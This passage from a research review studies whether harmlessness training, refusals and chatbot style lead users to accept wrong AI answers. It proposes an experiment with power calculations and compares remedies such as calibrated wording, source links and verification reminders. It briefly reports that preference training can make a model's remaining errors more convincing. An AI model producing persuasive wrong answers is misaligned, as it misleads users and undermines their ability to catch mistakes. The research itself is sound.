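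**Refusals.** Each participant would read two short exchanges before seeing any test answers. One third would see two ordinary answers, one third two knowledge refusals, and one third two refusals of dangerous requests. Everyone would then see test answers from the same pool. Showing the refusals first avoids a weakness of Nahar and colleagues' null result, because participants in that study gave many of their ratings before seeing any refusal.

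**Outcomes.** Participants would decide whether to use each answer, look it up or give a different one, and would earn a bonus for being right. They would also estimate the chance that the AI's answer was right. The researchers would log page visits and reading time, because people may check answers less without accepting more of them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people whom the AI had asked about their preferences spent an average of 55 seconds reading its recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They did not open sources detectably less often.

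If participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, one could calculate RAIR, RSR and Guo and colleagues' losses. But answering first could change their behaviour, because people often stick to an answer they have given. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of another experiment, people's reliance level was closer to ideal when they had answered first. Instead, a separate group could answer the questions without AI, which would keep the main experiment closer to ordinary chatbot use. RAIR and RSR would then need their own smaller study.

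A pilot study should check that the errors are neither obvious nor impossible to spot. In Zheng and colleagues' pilot with 21 people, six noticed a recommendation that broke one of the user's requirements, but only one noticed a factual error. If nearly everyone accepts the wrong answers, harmlessness training can't raise acceptance much further.

Training may change which errors a model makes, and the errors that remain could be more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found after preference training. Matched answers would miss this, so researchers should also test each model's own typical errors. They should also run both versions on a large sample of real questions to measure how often each one answers and how often it is wrong. They can then combine the results using the accepted-errors product.

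### How many people it would take

Suppose each participant sees 16 right and eight wrong answers, and people accept about 60% of the wrong ones. Chance alone would give a participant's acceptance rate for wrong answers a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.03. People also differ in how readily they accept answers. If that spread has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it adds 0.04, for a total variance of 0.07.

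An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual significance threshold, requires

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ difference²

For a difference of five percentage points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.07 ÷ 0.05² = 439 people in each group, or about 880 in total. Testing whether the effect of training is five points larger in the original style than in the neutral one needs about four times as many people, roughly 3,500, because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty.

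The full design has 12 groups, one for each combination of two kinds of model, two styles and three kinds of opening exchange. With 300 people per group (3,600 in total), it could detect an overall effect of training of about 2.5 points and an effect of refusals of about three points. It would probably still miss an effect as small as the implied truth effect. Detecting a one-point effect of refusals would take about 11,000 people for each kind of opening exchange.

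Most existing studies are much smaller. The 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. Under the same assumptions, an experiment of that size with two groups could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more.

Results can also depend on the number of questions. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, reports that refusals fell by ten points in a test with ten prompts, but that the effect disappeared with 50. The experiment should therefore draw each participant's 24 questions from a pool of at least a hundred, and its analysis should allow for differences between questions, people and training runs.

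One equation can test for both kinds of change:

z(chance of accepting) = *a* + *b* × right + *t* × trained + *s* × right × trained

Here "right" is +½ for a correct answer and −½ for a wrong one, and "trained" is 1 for the model with harmlessness training and 0 for the other. The number *t* is the change in readiness to accept answers (the fall in c), and *s* is the change in sensitivity (d′). The full analysis would add terms for style and refusals.

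### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that harmlessness training makes people accept more wrong answers without making the answers more accurate. A statistically insignificant result would not refute it, because the experiment might have been too small to detect the effect. In *Phantom Gains*, for example, the tests could show only that any change in refusals was smaller than about 11 points, so there could have been no effect or an important one.

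Before collecting data, the researchers should therefore state the smallest increase in acceptance of wrong answers they consider important, such as three points. If the whole 95% range for the change fell below that, and sensitivity had not dropped by an amount also set in advance, the result would count strongly against the hypothesis. With 3,600 people, the range would extend about 1.7 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would put the whole range below three points.

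Some results would support only part of the hypothesis. If acceptance rose equally in both styles, training would have affected reliance, but not through tone or layout. If only the harmlessness refusals raised acceptance, people would be treating a check for harm as evidence that answers are correct. If people accepted more answers, both right and wrong, but could tell them apart as well as before, whether they were worse off would depend on how harmful their mistakes were.

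### Stakes, feedback and repeated use

In the invented dataset, training leads the user to accept three more right answers and two more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the user is better off overall. The change becomes harmful once accepting a wrong answer does more than 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Many medical errors would easily exceed that threshold, while trivia errors might not.

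Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people rely on AI more critically when being right is worth the effort, for example when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss. An experiment with small bonuses could therefore overestimate overreliance in serious decisions. Varying the size of the bonus and the penalty for accepting errors would show how much the stakes affect reliance, although researchers can't ethically make the penalties as serious as a wrong drug dose.

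Feedback and practice can change behaviour within minutes. Benk and Miller had 290 people decide whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without, and some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not detectably differ between groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present than people without AI. In two of the three groups with recommendations, they needed even less in the second half. People who worked alone showed no such shift, and neither did those who could explore the evidence with AI but got no recommendation.

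That shift could have come from practice with the AI or from the end of feedback, because both happened together. A reliance experiment should vary the two separately. Some people would learn immediately which answers were wrong, some would learn a day later, and some would never learn, as often happens in ordinary chatbot use.

Raees and Papangelis found that few studies follow reliance over time. To do so, researchers could randomly assign each person to one version of a chatbot for two months and give them the same kind of test at the start, middle and end. Because planting errors in people's real work would be unethical, the wrong answers should appear only in these test sessions, on harmless subjects, and researchers should correct them afterwards.

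Each round should also include questions that participants answer without AI. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people's learning was related to how appropriately they relied on AI. Someone who learns a subject from a chatbot may later reject more of its errors, while someone who stops practising may lose the ability to spot them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, call the long-term habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement "overdependence". They note that it can occur without the person ever accepting a wrong answer, so acceptance rates alone would not detect it.

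### Usage logs

Developers could study far more people through their own records. If a developer randomly assigned users to two versions of a model, it could compare what each group did after right and wrong answers without asking them anything. Someone would first have to grade a sample of the answers for accuracy, because the records don't show which were wrong.

The records also don't show what users believed, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) recorded 77 people as they did three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation, and measured overreliance by how much of the misinformation reached each person's final work. It associates high overreliance with skimming an answer and copying all of it, and low overreliance with reading the answer carefully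 and copying only the relevant parts.

Copying is still an imperfect sign of reliance, because a user may copy an answer to check it elsewhere, or believe it and copy nothing. People who ask for a draft email will also copy more than people who ask about biodiversity, whichever version they use. Random assignment makes the two groups of users similar, but harmlessness training changes which requests get an answer, so the answered requests may not be comparable. The developer should therefore compare only requests that both versions would answer, and use a smaller experiment to check that copying is related to reliance in the same way for both.

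Reports of real harm are even harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models review 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. They counted a case as overreliance only if all three models agreed that people had relied on AI without adequate checking. These cases became more numerous as AI became more common, and they remained a substantial share of all incidents. But the database doesn't record how often people relied on AI without anything going wrong, so we can't tell from these counts whether one way of training a model leads to more overreliance than another.

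## What reduces misplaced trust?

A useful remedy reduces people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. If it reduces both equally, it only changes their response bias.

Four experiments report enough to apply this test. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* had 308 people each answer eight hard two-option questions with a chatbot that explained its answer, linked to sources, did both or did neither. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, either unaltered or with one of three changes meant to make them think. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* had 192 people answer eight medical questions and showed three quarters of them how uncertain the model was. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) retrained a model to sound sure only when it was right.

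In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the remedy and the second is with it.

| Remedy | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Links to sources | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Explanation and links | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | 67% → 80% | 78% → 77% |
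| Reminder to verify | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% |
| Final answer left out | Bo and colleagues | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% |
| Uncertain words shaded | *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| Uncertainty score for each step | *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |
| One score for the whole answer | *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
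| Wording trained to match correctness | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 84% → 81% | 76% → 41% |

Chance could explain several of the smaller changes. Bo and colleagues' figures cover only law school admission questions where people's first answers differed from the advice. People in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* accepted more wrong answers than right ones to begin with, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

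### Training the wording

Linguistic calibration means training a model so that its wording conveys how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues used three set phrases to match wording to confidence, but training can also change tone and the amount of detail.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a small model, Mistral-7B, answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model played a listener and, with the answer blanked out, decided from the phrasing whether to accept each response. The researchers gave the top rank to both right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted. They then trained the first model to favour higher-ranked responses. This training penalises convincing wrong answers, which ordinary preference training can reward.

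Five people then judged both versions' answers to 100 questions, skipping any they already knew the answer to. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the retrained one, but almost the same number of right answers (31 and 30). No other remedy in the table did as well. Part of the gain probably came from admissions of ignorance. In an automatic test, the retrained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, compared with 1% before, and those were mostly questions on which the original model did badly. The human test is weak evidence about ordinary users because it involved only five people judging trivia.

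A long answer contains many claims, each with its own chance of being right. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore defined calibration by its effect on readers. A model is linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

To train for this, they had a model write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merged these into one paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and the first model learned to write such summaries directly. It then received a reward based on the forecasts of a simulated reader:

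reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model has a 60% chance of being right. If its text leaves the reader 60% sure of its answer, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67. If the text overstates confidence and leaves the reader 95% sure, the average reward falls to 0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05 = −1.23.

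Human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with this model than with one trained only for accuracy, and at least about as accurate. But the readers were instructed to ignore what they already knew, so the test shows what the text conveyed, not how people would use it in practice. The text was also clumsy. In a sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, nearly every sentence contains a percentage or a phrase such as "I believe".

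The tests with human readers used only small models from 2023. In automatic tests, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method also worked on a newer model ten times the size. However, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) still described research on confidence expressed in words as "underdeveloped", and it is unknown how much either method would improve a current model.

### Marking doubtful passages

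The two experiments that highlighted uncertain words without changing the text had opposite results. People accepted less advice, both right and wrong, in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but about six points more of each in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Neither experiment found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In both experiments, the marks were based on the probability that the model gave to each word. That probability can be low merely because two synonyms fit equally well, and high even when the claim is false. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for flagging uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unflagged text. It also warns that the method gives its lowest uncertainty to errors that a model repeats every time, which are the ones users most need to see flagged.

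Labels on whole answers have a small effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. The difference in ratings between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same size, and the confidence signs shifted ratings of both about equally.

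These labels could not have helped anyone, because they were unrelated to correctness. If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the gap would grow from about 0.15 points to roughly 0.3, assuming the two effects simply add up. People might pay more attention to the labels once they learned that they were accurate.

Users would also need to know what confidence labels mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

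Vague doubt may do little to stop people from accepting faulty answers. Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in recommendations, then later showed participants each mistake and asked whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the mistake, 90% when they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% when they had noticed nothing. Such memories are not fully reliable, but the gap suggests that a remedy should lead people to the specific error, not just make them uneasy.

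### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources can help people find a specific error in an answer, which may be why they helped in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against the chatbot's answer when its sources contradicted it.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and several wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible. When the chatbot was wrong, links still raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The links were all real and relevant, and most led to accurate pages. The benefit could disappear with worse links, since Li and Aral found that people barely reacted to broken ones.

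Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, explanations with these effects help people overall when the chatbot is right more than 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 6.5) = 57% of the time. Current chatbots often pass both that threshold and the one for Si and colleagues' explanations, so removing explanations makes sense only where accepting an error is especially harmful.

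Three of the 12 explanations that supported wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The comparison rests on three questions, and the researchers did not create the contradictions deliberately. But it suggests that contradictions can warn people that an answer is wrong. Training that makes arguments more coherent without making them more accurate, as happened in Wen and colleagues' reading task, may remove that warning. A tool that pointed out contradictions would help people notice them.

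### Showing what was checked

In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, "TRUE" stamps stopped people from treating unstamped headlines as verified. A chatbot could similarly label each claim as supported by a source, contradicted by a source or not checked. The "not checked" label would matter most, because without it readers would have to guess what a missing label means.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which highlighting text according to its factuality made answers easier to check and raised trust. The extra trust is an improvement only if it goes to true claims, so a trial of such labels should count how many true and false claims people accept under each label.

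After declining a dangerous request, a chatbot could also say that it declined because of the danger, and that the refusal is no evidence that its other answers are accurate. No one seems to have tested such a statement. Nahar and colleagues found that refusals, with or without a reason, had no detectable effect on ratings of other answers, so there may be little misplaced trust to correct. The statement would still tell users whether they had received a harmlessness refusal or a knowledge refusal. If it followed every refusal, though, it could become as easy to ignore as a standing disclaimer.

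### Answering first, pausing and reminders

Other remedies target the user's habits. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, for instance by adding a delay or asking for their own answer first. These reduced overreliance, but Zheng and colleagues note that people rate such interventions less favourably.

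Answering a question before seeing the AI's advice does not offer much protection when the question is hard. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first. On the law school questions, people with unaltered advice still switched to the AI's answer 56% of the time when it was wrong and conflicted with their own. Because nobody saw the advice straight away, the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted more wrong advice if they hadn't answered first.

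One of the three changes was to show people the reasoning but leave them to work out the final answer. On the law school questions, this lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 19 points and of right advice by 8. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, this change helps when the AI is wrong in more than 8 ÷ (8 + 19) = 30% of disagreements. For highlighting, the threshold is 44%.

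Results were worse in a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, where people had to do a calculation to find the number the AI was recommending. They became less willing to use the advice, whether or not it was helpful. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their first estimate.

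The simplest change, a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information, worked best. On the law school questions, it raised the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). The same sentence accompanied right and wrong advice, so it could help only by prompting people to think. The result is fragile because it was one of many comparisons, the effect did not appear in the bean task, and people's final accuracy did not detectably improve. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, too few to learn to ignore the reminder. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings "fail".

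The effects of teaching may last longer than those of a reminder. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on AI were less likely than others to accept suggested prompts unchanged. Well-specified prompts helped all the students judge whether the AI's responses were correct, but helped those who had attended the workshop more.

### What the laboratories tell their models

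OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible responses to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. *LACIE* ranks answers similarly, but by whether a listener accepts them rather than by how they sound.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. They should be tactful without being dishonest, and avoid needless warnings and caveats. When they decline a request, they should say so rather than pass off a weakened answer as their best effort. This rules out the kind of partial compliance that people in *Let Them Down Easy!* disliked least. But the models need not always give a reason for declining, so a user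 may still be unable to tell which kind of refusal it was.

The constitution also says that people can reasonably depend on a source they can't check, such as an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. The second condition is close to what sensitivity measures. But both documents state intentions, and neither presents evidence on whether users of the resulting models accept fewer wrong answers.

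### The cost of colder answers

Removing warmth would be a mistake if it also made people reject good advice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, asking people about their preferences left them more satisfied and raised their acceptance of faultless recommendations by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. If 90% of recommendations were faultless, people would accept 13.5 more good ones and 1.3 more bad ones per 100 recommendations. Dropping the questions would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation did more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which may be true of drug doses but probably not of earbuds.

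A better response might be for the assistant to keep asking questions and then prompt people to check its recommendations. People accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. They seem to have checked least carefully where they felt best understood, so a prompt would help most there.

Remedies can also make a chatbot seem less helpful or less polite. All three of Bo and colleagues' changes lowered ratings of how helpful the advice was, even the reminder that seemed to improve people's choices. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' model gave rude answers when its confidence was high. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers left combining calibration with politeness to future work.

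A calibrated model can admit doubt politely. In Pak and colleagues' quiz, students accepted fewer false answers from the polite chatbot than from the neutral one. Clear prose can also help people catch mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* says most people should be able to spot the contradiction about Brazil because the answer was short and needed no special knowledge, but that they might miss the same contradiction in a long, technical answer.
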